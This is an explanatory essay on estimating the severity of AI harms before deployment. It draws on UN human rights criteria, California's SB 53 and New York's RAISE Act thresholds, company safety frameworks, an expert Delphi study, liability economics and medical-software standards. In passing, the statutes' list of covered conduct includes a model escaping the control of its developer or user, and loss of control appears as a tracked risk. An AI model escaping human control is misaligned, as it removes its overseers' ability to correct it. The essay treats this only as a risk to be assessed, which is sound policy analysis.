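# Assessing how bad an AI system's harms could become before it is deployed

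## What it means to assess severity before deployment

Assessing the severity of an AI system's harms before deployment means estimating, before anyone uses the system, how much damage it could do. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require some version of this estimate, and several AI companies have written it into their own safety policies. The estimate differs from a performance test because a system that does its job correctly nearly every time can still seriously harm someone on the few occasions when it fails.

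A tool that scores benefit claims for fraud and a general-purpose language model have little in common. A welfare agency buys the scoring tool for one job, checking claims from people the agency can identify. The tool reads a claim (income, household, address, past payments) and returns a number. Claims with high numbers go to an investigator or, in some agencies, have their payments stopped until someone has reviewed them. The language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, write prose and computer code, and carry out tasks when connected to other software. It has no single intended use, and the company that releases it cannot list the people it will affect.

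A system's provider is the organisation that develops or supplies it, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its own work. The fraud tool's provider is the software vendor, and its deployer is the agency. The language model's provider is an AI company, and its deployers may number in the hundreds of thousands, from hospitals to two-person shops. An assessment before use is *ex ante*, and a judgement after something has gone wrong is *ex post*. A hazard is a possible source of harm, while a harm is damage that people, property, institutions or the environment actually suffer. The fraud tool's tendency to misread irregular incomes is a hazard, which becomes a harm when a family misses its rent because of a misreading.

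Likelihood is how probable a harm is, and severity is how bad it would be if it happened. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm. The definition leaves open how to combine the two, which causes a good deal of disagreement.

An impact assessment is a documented procedure for identifying who could suffer harm, how badly, and what someone will do about it. The practice comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of environmental effects before they build a dam or a highway. Other countries and other fields then adopted the idea. Privacy officials were writing privacy impact assessments by the 1990s, and since 2018 the EU's data protection regulation has required a similar document for high-risk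 uses of personal data. In 2019, Canada's federal government issued a directive requiring departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, before they automate decisions about people. The EU's AI Act later required certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess effects on fundamental rights.

### Scale, scope and irremediable character

Assessing severity requires criteria for what makes one harm worse than another. A widely borrowed set comes from the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles are not legally binding. They call on companies to judge the severity of their effects on people by "scale, scope and irremediable character", and to do so before a new activity begins, before major decisions such as a product launch, and periodically afterwards.

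Scale means how badly an impact hurts a person who suffers it, although in everyday speech the word usually refers to how many. Scope is the number of people affected. A companion guide, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines irremediable character as any limit on the ability to restore people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the impact. Compensation counts only to the extent that it achieves this. An impact can qualify as severe on any one of these grounds, though the guide adds that a graver or more widespread impact tends to be harder to repair.

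Suppose the welfare agency handles a million claims a year, the tool flags 2 per cent of them, and half the flags are wrong. Scope is then 10,000 people a year. Scale depends on what a flag sets off. A claimant may never notice if an official only rereads the file, but may fall behind on rent within a month if the payment stops. Repair is possible for someone with savings, because the agency can send the missing money later, but a late payment does not restore a lost tenancy. Delay can also make a repairable harm permanent. The United Nations gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers who have had to move away for other jobs by the time a remedy arrives, and a claimant whose appeal takes a year is in much the same position.

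For the language model, scale ranges from a wrong cooking time to help with a weapon. Scope has no natural limit, since the same flaw is in every copy and every conversation. If the provider has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, nobody can recall the copies. The three criteria still apply, but they are harder to assess. The United Nations wants an assessment to establish how a particular activity, in its setting, would affect identifiable people. The agency can do that for its claimants, but the provider of a general-purpose model has no specific context to start from. The closest guidance in the Guiding Principles is for companies with more suppliers and customers than they can check, which are advised to find the general areas where the danger to people is greatest and begin there. AI companies do roughly this when they single out biological weapons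 or cyberattacks for close study.

Even a small organisation needs serious procedures if its potential impacts are grave. The United Nations gives the example of a firm with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict zone. The same applies to a five-person vendor whose software can stop a family's income.

### Why severity ranks ahead of likelihood

Ordinary risk management treats likelihood and severity as equally important. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the international standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to spend effort in proportion. Under the UN text, however, severity is the predominant factor for risks to human rights, and a low probability cannot by itself justify giving a severe impact lower priority.

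The two rules can rank the same faults in opposite orders. Suppose the fraud tool has one fault that will almost certainly delay a payment by a week for 10,000 claimants this year, and another that has a 1 per cent chance of cutting off 500 claimants for the whole year. Weighted by likelihood, the first fault disrupts 10,000 weeks of payments and the second 260 (0.01 × 500 × 52), so the agency would fix the delays first. Under the Guiding Principles, it would fix the second fault first, because some of those 500 people would lose things that no later payment restores.

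In the United Nations' reasoning, the ranking only sets the order in which a company addresses its impacts. The company remains answerable for all of them, including the minor ones. A delay is legitimate if the harm could still be put right should it occur, and a harm does not become repairable because it is unlikely. The guide also separates risks to people from risks to the company. Judging risks by their average outcome suits the company much better, because an insurer or a large agency faces thousands of small risks and ends up near the average, while a household that loses its home suffers far more than the average loss.

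A strict reading of the rule, though, would direct all effort to the most remote catastrophe anyone could describe, and someone can always describe one for a general-purpose model. The guide is less strict. It accepts that probability may help set the order in which harms are addressed "in some circumstances", and says only that a low probability *alone* does not excuse delay. But it gives no probability below which a harm can be ignored, so an assessor needs a separate test of which worst cases to take seriously. Legislators usually ask whether a harm is "reasonably foreseeable".

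### Thresholds in numbers

Severity in the Guiding Principles is relative. A company compares its impacts with one another and addresses the most severe first. This does little to help a legislature decide which developers owe extra duties to the public. Legislatures have instead set severity thresholds, levels of harm above which those duties begin.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, sets the best-known threshold. The act covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which it identifies by the amount of computation used to train them. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than ..." or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

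Either way, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists these as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human intervention, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime if a human did it; and escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as lost property, and the definition excludes harm from information that a person could have found in much the same form elsewhere.

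New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, now has the same definition. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a developer has to know what that term covers before it makes any public claim about its models.

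Lawmakers chose the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and no fact about AI determines either figure. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that set the threshold at more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. New York's bill began at 100 or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The $1 billion threshold did not change.

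These laws don't cover the fraud tool, because it is not a frontier model and its errors involve no weapon, crime or escape from human control. If it wrongly stopped payments to 10,000 families and half of them lost their homes, the harm would be severe by every one of the UN criteria but would fall outside SB 53. SB 53's threshold covers sudden disasters caused by the most powerful models. An assessor who uses it as a general measure of severity will miss most of the harm that narrow systems do to people.

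AI companies have also set their own thresholds, most of them higher than California's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for the gravest dangers, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the lowest reading of that definition, 2,000 people or $200 billion, is 40 times California's threshold for people and 200 times its threshold for money. OpenAI says it set its thresholds high deliberately so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its safety work also covers many lesser harms.

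OpenAI keeps a second document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of systemic risk includes "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages". This wording is close to that of California's statute, but it mentions only fatalities, whereas ten deaths and sixty serious injuries in one incident would exceed the statute's threshold. The phrase follows the word "including", so it need not exclude injuries, and the company commits elsewhere in the document to the statutory definition. Still, an analyst working from the company's summary could wrongly leave injuries out of the count.

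Anthropic, another developer of frontier models, uses "catastrophic risk" for two different levels of harm. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term in what the company calls its plain meaning, the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new biological and chemical weapons, one benchmark in the policy is an event with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other regulation, uses the statutory meaning. In its advice to governments on regulating the industry, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition in line with California's.

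This is not improper, and the company explains the difference in a footnote. But 51 serious injuries are far less severe than the destabilisation of global systems, so a sentence like "the catastrophic risk from this model is very low" can be true in one sense and false in the other. For example, evidence that a model cannot bring about a pandemic does not show that it couldn't help someone kill sixty people.

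Saeri and colleagues took a different approach and built a graded scale. In late 2025 they put 24 kinds of AI risk to 272 experts in a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then may revise; this one ran for three rounds. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on the scale of a civilisation to things such as privacy or democratic norms. The next level down, "severe", runs up to a million deaths and covers losses from $100 million to $10 billion. Below it lies "substantial", with 1 to 99 casualties and losses of $1 million to $100 million. (As the authors summarise the levels, a loss of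 $50 billion belongs to none of them.)

The California threshold's death and dollar figures fall at different levels on this scale. Fifty-one deaths are substantial, while a billion dollars in damage is severe, one level up. OpenAI's threshold also spans two levels, since thousands of deaths are severe and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage are catastrophic.

Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Their estimates were 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. When they assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures, both estimates fell to 12 per cent, and no risk fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small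 changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 per cent mark. A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for a far worse event, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one case.

Mean severity is less useful than the chance of catastrophe for assessing how bad an AI system's harms could become, because two risks can have nearly the same mean and very different worst cases. In the study, the five risks with the highest mean severity score between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, but their chance of catastrophe ranges from 12.8 per cent, for false information, to 21.5 per cent.

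### A small harm to millions or a grave harm to a few

Suppose the agency must choose between two versions of its fraud tool. One requires two million claimants to submit an extra document, which takes each of them twenty minutes. The other requires no extra document but wrongly cuts off 40 households a year, all of which lose their homes. The minutes add up to about 667,000 hours, or 76 years. Valued at $15 an hour, that time is worth $10 million, or $250,000 for each home saved.

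Someone who adds harms together must then call the first version worse if a lost home counts for less than $250,000. Many people will resist this calculation because each of the 40 households is harmed far more than any of the two million. But refusing ever to add harms also has a strange result, since a fault that costs one household six weeks' income would then be worse than one that costs every household in the country a month's income. The Guiding Principles do not settle the matter. Gravity and the number of people affected both count towards severity, and either may be enough, but the text gives no weights for comparing them.

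The American statutes, perhaps by accident, add up financial losses across people but do not count minor injuries, however many there are. If a model acting on its own stole $100 from each of 12 million people in one incident, the $1.2 billion loss would exceed the threshold. If it caused a minor injury to each of the same 12 million, the number of serious injuries would still be zero. The single-incident rule similarly keeps harms from adding up over time. On a natural reading, sixty deaths from bad medical advice in sixty unconnected conversations are sixty incidents, each far below the threshold, and bad advice may not be on the list of covered conduct at all.

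The choice is often less stark than this, because "twenty minutes each" is itself an average. Some of the two million claimants have no printer, read the language poorly, or are in hospital when the letter arrives. If one in 10,000 misses the deadline and loses the benefit altogether, that is 200 households, five times as many as the other version harms. The United Nations advises companies to consider that the gravest impact may fall on people who are already vulnerable, and that an impact that seems minor at first could become serious if nobody deals with it. So before weighing a broad harm against a deep one, an assessor should find out how the broad harm is distributed. If the two still conflict, it helps to report gravity, numbers and reparability separately, because a single combined score hides how somebody chose to weigh them.

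### Harms with no common unit

A threshold that pairs a number of people with a sum of money implies an exchange rate between them. Dividing one by the other gives the following.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft (California Assembly) | more than 100 dead or seriously injured | over $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted (California Legislature) | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | over $1 billion | $20 million |
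| Severe harm (OpenAI) | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions | roughly $100 million |
| Catastrophic level (Saeri and colleagues) | more than 1 million dead | over $100 billion | $100,000 |

The drafters presumably meant these lines as thresholds for concern rather than as prices on lives, and three of the four count injuries along with deaths. Still, the implied rates of dollars per death differ by a factor of a thousand, which affects results. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 did more than $100 billion of damage and killed more than a thousand people, so on the Delphi scale it was catastrophic by financial damage but only severe by deaths. An expert who pictures a financial disaster will reach the top of that scale much sooner than one who pictures an epidemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have concentrated on the kind of harm that was easiest to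 quantify.

There is no natural way to put a number on damage to an election. Human rights law does not rank rights, because, as the United Nations explains, it treats them as indivisible. The right to life and the right to take part in public affairs appear in the same covenant with no order of precedence. The law does allow particular impacts to be compared, and two of the three UN criteria, the number of people affected and whether the harm can be remedied, are easier to apply to both a death and a corrupted vote. A court can order a local election to be held again, but no court can remedy the harm if the winner of a national election has used the office to abolish elections. The third criterion, gravity, is harder to compare, and for unclear cases the guide recommends consulting the people whose rights are at stake.

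The Delphi study still had to compare the gravity of different harms, because its purpose was to put them on a common scale. Its designers wrote verbal descriptions to match the numbers, and placed "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" at the top level with a million deaths. They concede that the match may be poor and that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. They argue, fairly, that they could not have collected estimates across such different harms without some rubric. But the 18 per cent chance of catastrophe from centralised power and the 21 per cent chance from weapons and cyberattacks may therefore be chances of quite different things, and anyone who ranks one above the other is relying on the rubric as much as on the experts. The study also asked about harm to AI systems themselves, for which the rubric had no column. The organisers told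 experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, but several could not make sense of the adaptation, and the designers left the answers out of their main charts.

Company practice has a similar gap. OpenAI's compliance framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. For the other three (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control), OpenAI estimates severity and probability before deployment. For manipulation, it describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing beforehand. Monitoring may well be the better remedy, but relying on it leaves the harm without an advance estimate. Anthropic's proposals to governments concentrate on four risks other than manipulation: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research.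 A model that helped to swing a national election without killing anyone or destroying property would meet neither threshold in California's definition.

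## The argument for requiring a severity check before deployment

Most products reach the market without anyone estimating how much damage they could do, and the courts deal with whatever goes wrong. The case for treating some AI systems differently has four premises:

1. Some harms are permanent, or too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.
2. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of these harms well, but an assessor can at least put a limit on their severity.
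3. A check costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.
4. The result of the check can change what the developer or deployer does.

The argument for requiring a severity check needs four premises to hold. The first is that money cannot make up for some harms; otherwise, lawsuits might be enough. The second is that the likelihoods of the harms are unknown; otherwise, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would do. The third and fourth are that the check does not cost too much and that someone acts on its results; otherwise, it is a waste, however great the danger.

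### When paying afterwards is not enough

The main alternative to checking in advance is liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it. Liability also gives firms a reason to prevent accidents before they happen, because they expect to pay for them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1984), the standard economic comparison, identifies four factors for choosing between liability and safety regulation: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay in full for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. On this basis, Shavell thought it sensible to leave typical accidents mainly to liability and to directly regulate activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

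Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court could order. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. This person will treat the accident like one that causes $30,000 of damage, because they would lose everything they have in either case. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on making it safe.

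Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) expresses this as a formula. Let x be spending on safety, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. The best level of spending for society minimises x + p(x)·h. A firm with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, instead minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y). It therefore ignores any harm beyond its assets and discounts the rest by the chance that nobody sues.

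Suppose a five-person vendor with $500,000 in assets sells a fraud tool that could do $10 million of harm to benefit claimants. Another $30,000 of testing would cut the chance of that harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, sparing the public $100,000 in expected harm. The testing is worth only $5,000 to the vendor if the claimants are certain to sue, and $2,500 if there is an even chance that they will, so the vendor skips it. The chance of a lawsuit may be lower still. Shavell points out that firms escape lawsuits when a harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people, and a claimant may never learn that a program flagged the claim.

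Even a large firm can cause more harm than it can pay for. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that probably no AI firm could pay on its own for a catastrophe as costly as Hurricane Katrina. Insurance would help, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer, who has $30,000, bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), which applies this reasoning to frontier AI, concludes that governments would have to make the insurance compulsory.

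Other lawyers have proposed changes to liability itself. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible firm can pay. A post from LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that a firm can afford to pay for and that reveal a larger danger. Its author concedes that this fails for dangers that give no warning before disaster. A separate LawAI commentary still favors liability over a tax on AI risk, on the ground that the harms will probably be traceable to particular systems and the companies behind them.

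The first premise contains two separate claims. One is that victims of permanent harm will go without a real remedy. This is true however rich the company is, because no payment brings back a dead patient. The other is that the threat of paying won't make companies careful enough. This depends on whether they can pay and whether anyone can and will sue. A rich company that expects to pay $5 million for each death will still take care, so the permanence of a harm is not, by itself, a reason to give up on liability.

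The weakness of liability does not show that regulation will do better. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them based on the average. As a result, safe firms take too much care and dangerous firms too little. Shavell found that it is usually best to combine the two methods, with a lower standard than regulation alone would set and liability to push the more dangerous firms beyond it. But if firms' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds nothing and only the standard makes firms take care. A duty to assess severity partly makes up for the regulator's lack of information, because the firm knows its own system best and must write down what it knows, but it also gives the firm a reason to understate the danger.

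### Assuming that the software will fail

Makers of medical devices already follow a standard that partly sets aside how likely harm is. IEC 62304, an international standard first issued in 2006, covers how software is developed and maintained in devices such as infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. It sorts software into three classes by the worst injury possible, according to *IEC 62304*, a guide from LDRA, which supplies software-testing tools. Class A software cannot injure anyone, class B can cause an injury but not a serious one, and class C can cause death or serious injury. The higher the class, the more work the manufacturer must do to comply.

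To assign the class, the manufacturer sets the probability of software failure at 1 and works out what would happen next. It does this because engineers have no agreed way to estimate a failure rate for software. They can test a thousand valves and count how many stick, but a thousand copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, which stay hidden until a particular input triggers them.

The standard treats only the software failure as certain, and the manufacturer still has to judge how likely the later steps leading to harm are. If the pump's software runs the motor ten times too fast, the patient is harmed only if nothing else stops the flow and nobody notices in time. Suppose a mechanical valve stops 99 out of 100 such surges and a nurse catches half of the rest. The chance of injury after a software failure is then at most 1 in 200.

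A 2015 amendment gave those later steps more weight. According to LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing*, manufacturers could previously move software from class C to B, or from B to A, by adding protective hardware outside the software. The amendment replaced this with a decision tree in which software starts in class C. If a failure cannot lead to a hazardous situation (circumstances that expose someone to a hazard), the software moves to class A. If it can, the software still moves to class A if the risk remaining after protections outside the software is acceptable. Otherwise, the software is class B or C, depending on how severe the possible injury is.

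BSI's *Medical device software*, the catalogue entry for the British edition, calls this a "risk-based approach". IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) made a matching change to the standard's introduction, replacing "hazard" with "hazardous situation". Severity still largely sets the class, but because risk includes likelihood, the chance that a failure leads to injury now counts as well.

A welfare agency could assess its fraud tool in the same way, by assuming that the tool will wrongly flag a claim and tracing the consequences. If an official has to reread the file before anything happens to the payment, that review is a protection outside the software, and the error usually causes a short delay. If the flag stops the payment automatically, no safeguard prevents the error from leaving the claimant's rent unpaid. The agency can also estimate the maximum total harm, because the tool cannot stop more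 payments than there are claims.

An assessor learns much less about the severity of possible harm by assuming that a general-purpose language model will fail. Software fails when it departs from its specification, and nobody can write a full specification for a model with no single intended use. The provider also doesn't know what protections each deployer has in place, if any. An assessor can assume that the model will do the most harmful thing it is capable of, but this puts an upper limit on the estimated harm only if there is good evidence of the model's capabilities.

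*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) questions whether advance assessment can work for AI at all. It argues that even sophisticated lists of risks will miss harms that appear only in use, because AI systems adapt, depend on changing data and behave differently in different settings. It calls for more attention to responsibility and compensation after harm occurs. This is a good reason not to rely on advance checks alone. But compensation works best for moderate harms that a company can afford, and the argument for checking in advance concerns harms too large for a company to pay for.

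The second premise can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because likelihood is sometimes easier to estimate than severity. An agency with five years of settled claims can run its tool on them and measure its error rate, but may have little idea how many of the affected families have savings to live on. An assessor who ignored likelihood in such a case would be ignoring the best evidence available.

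### What a check has to be worth

Whether a check is cheap depends on what it can save. Let p be the probability that the system causes the harm if nobody checks it, L the loss if it does, and d the chance that the check prevents the harm. Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. With one, it is p·(1 − d)·L, so the check saves p·d·L on average. On the other side are b, the cost of the check and of any delay, and f, the expected cost of false alarms, in which a check holds back a harmless system. The check is worth doing if

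p·d·L > b + f

or, rearranged, if p is greater than (b + f) ÷ (d·L).

Suppose the loss is $10 million, the check costs $5,000 and catches the problem half the time, and there are no false alarms. Then d·L is $5 million, and the check is worth its cost if p exceeds $5,000 ÷ $5 million, or 0.001. An assessor who knows only that p lies between 0.0001 and 0.01 can't tell whether to run the check, because it would save an average of $500 at the bottom of that range and $50,000 at the top.

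An assessor who is willing to guess how likely each value of p is can get further, because the saving is proportional to p and only the average matters. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is about 0.005 and the check saves five times what it costs. If the true value is either 0.0001 or 0.01, and the lower figure is ten times as likely, the average is exactly 0.001 and the check breaks even. The evidence does not favour either guess.

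Estimating severity can sometimes settle the question without a better estimate of p. In the table, the check stays the same and only the loss changes.

| Loss if the harm occurs | Probability at which the check breaks even | Result if p is between 0.0001 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.02 | The check never pays |
| $10 million | 0.001 | It depends on p |
| $1 billion | 0.00001 | The check always pays |

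At these costs, the check is worth paying for at every likelihood in the range if the loss is above $100 million, and at none of them if the loss is below $1 million. The assessor needs to know more about likelihood only if the loss falls between those figures. This is somewhat circular, because an assessor needs a rough idea of the loss before paying for a check that estimates it. One way around this is to sort systems cheaply into classes first, as in IEC 62304.

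The top row also applies to the five-person vendor's decision about its own $10 million risk, because the vendor cannot lose more than the $500,000 it owns. The check would be worth the vendor's money only if the probability were above 0.02, and the highest value in the range is 0.01. The vendor will therefore not choose to run a check even when the public would gain ten times what the check costs, which is a reason to make checks compulsory.

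The premise that a check costs little is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because the assessor's fee is often the smallest part of the cost. If a check wrongly holds back 2 per cent of harmless systems, at a cost of $500,000 each, f is about 10 and the break-even probability triples to 0.003. Delay can cost more. If the fraud tool would have saved the agency $100,000 a month, a one-month wait raises b from 5 to 105 and the break-even probability to 0.021, more than twice the top of the range. A check that runs alongside other preparations without delaying deployment avoids this cost.

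Advance checks also spend money on systems that would never have hurt anyone. If one system in a thousand causes serious harm, checks at $5,000 each cost $5 million for every harmful system, while a court that acts only after harm has one case to investigate. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2013) makes this point about negligence, the rule under which a firm pays only if it took too little care. Courts examine the firm's conduct only when harm has occurred, so they can often examine it in more detail. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's survey *liability for accidents* (2008) cites several estimates that put the administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

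### Whether anyone will act on the result

d depends on people as well as tests, because a check prevents harm only if it finds a problem and someone then acts on it. If a check finds 80 per cent of serious faults and managers act on 60 per cent of the findings, d is 0.48. If the agency has already signed the contract and will switch the tool on regardless of the findings, d is zero, and the check is not worthwhile however large the possible loss.

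An organization can act on a finding without cancelling the system. The agency could keep the fraud tool but require an official to review each flag before a payment stops, and a model's provider could restrict who gets access. These options make a check more useful because a moderately worrying result can lead to a moderate response. If the only choices are release and cancellation, managers who have spent two years on a project will usually find a reason to release it.

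A judgment-proof developer has a weak incentive to act even on a clear warning. The vendor with $500,000 may learn that its tool is likely to do $10 million of harm and still find release profitable. The law can give someone else the power to block the release, or penalize the developer for releasing the system against the findings. A duty merely to write the assessment changes d only if the assessment reaches someone who can use it. How often assessments change decisions in practice is an empirical question.

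### Planning for the worst

An assessor who cannot tell whether the probability of a harm is 0.0001 or 0.01 might prefer a decision rule that leaves out probabilities, such as maximin. Under this rule, the assessor chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, gives an odd answer in the case of the fraud tool. If the agency releases the tool unchecked, the worst outcome is a loss of $10 million. If it checks first, the worst outcome is that the check misses the fault and the agency loses $10 million plus the $5,000 it spent on the check. Maximin therefore ranks an imperfect check below no check at all. It ranks never releasing the tool above both, provided that going without the tool costs less than $10 million.

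Weaker forms of worst-case reasoning do support checks. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two ideas behind them. The first, ambiguity aversion, is that people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The assessor would then use 0.01, the top of the range, and the check would save ten times its cost on average. The second, risk avoidance, is to give extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. If p were known to be 0.0005, the check would cost $5,000 and save $2,500 on average, but a risk-avoiding agency could reasonably buy it, as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

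The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is the best-known rule of this kind. Under its weak form, scientific uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify delaying precautions, while under its strong form, the uncertainty is itself a reason to take them.

The climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner set out in 2006 when maximin would be a reasonable way to apply the principle. He took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject could lead to an outcome they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher of climate policy, finds that all scholars of the principle agree on this last point. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects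 Gardiner's larger claim to have found the core of precaution, and argues that various practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about caution.

The fraud tool fails the first of Gardiner's conditions, because the agency can measure error rates on old claims. The agency should therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with extra weight for grave harms if it chooses. A frontier model that might help someone build a biological weapon comes closer to meeting the conditions, because the probabilities are unreliable and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The condition about gains is harder to judge. People who expect such models to speed up the search for cures care a great deal about what they would lose by waiting, while people who expect slightly better office software may not. Much of the disagreement about precaution in AI is about the size of the benefits.

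The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued against the strong form of the precautionary principle and for a narrow version. His main objection is that the strong form gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Releasing a diagnostic tool may harm patients through its errors, and holding it back may harm patients whose disease it would have caught. A rule that forbids any step that might cause serious harm forbids both choices. People who think the rule favours one choice have usually noticed only the risks of the other.

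Sunstein also warns of probability neglect, the tendency to react to how frightening an outcome is and forget how unlikely it is. Maximin ignores probability by design, treating a one-in-a-billion disaster exactly like a one-in-a-hundred disaster of the same size. Someone therefore has to decide which possibilities to consider, as American environmental regulators did in 1986 when they replaced a duty to analyse the worst case with one limited to reasonably foreseeable effects. Repeated caution can also do harm. An agency that rejects ten improvements in turn because each might go wrong keeps an old process that may be wrongly cutting off more families than any of the ten would have.

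Sunstein does, however, accept a limited form of precaution against catastrophes. When the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it, avoiding it may be reasonable, as long as the precaution is not too costly and does not create comparable dangers. A severity check can meet both conditions more easily than a ban can. It costs less, and if it reveals nothing alarming, it delays the system's benefits only a little. The argument is weaker for an open-ended delay, and the value of waiting depends a good deal on what people would learn in the meantime.

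### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Two economic models give opposite advice on how quickly to adopt a technology that might prove harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If that disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back and keep suffering damage. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so waiting produces information. The best policy in this model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later, starting in the sectors where the possible damage is smallest.

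In one example, a new technology has a 20 per cent initial probability of being harmful, and a disaster, if there is to be one, takes an average of 20 years to appear. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and there is an even chance that a sector cannot switch back. After 20 years without trouble, the probability that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. The faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly because its possible damage grows along with its abilities.

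These waits are long partly because the new technology starts exactly as good as the old one, so there is almost nothing to gain from adopting it early. In the slower case, the paper's formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years. A technology that was already much better on the first day would justify an earlier start. The version Acemoglu and Lensman published in 2024 makes narrower claims. It describes the slow-then-fast path as typical and limits the result about faster technologies to cases of large damage.

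Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology, so no harm can be discovered then if nobody uses it.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. Suppose also that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and if adoption is reversible, a harmful technology can then be withdrawn. The 70 per cent chance of a safe second period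 is worth 0.63 today, so immediate adoption has an expected net benefit of 0.43. Immediate adoption remains worthwhile up to a probability of harm of about 39 per cent.

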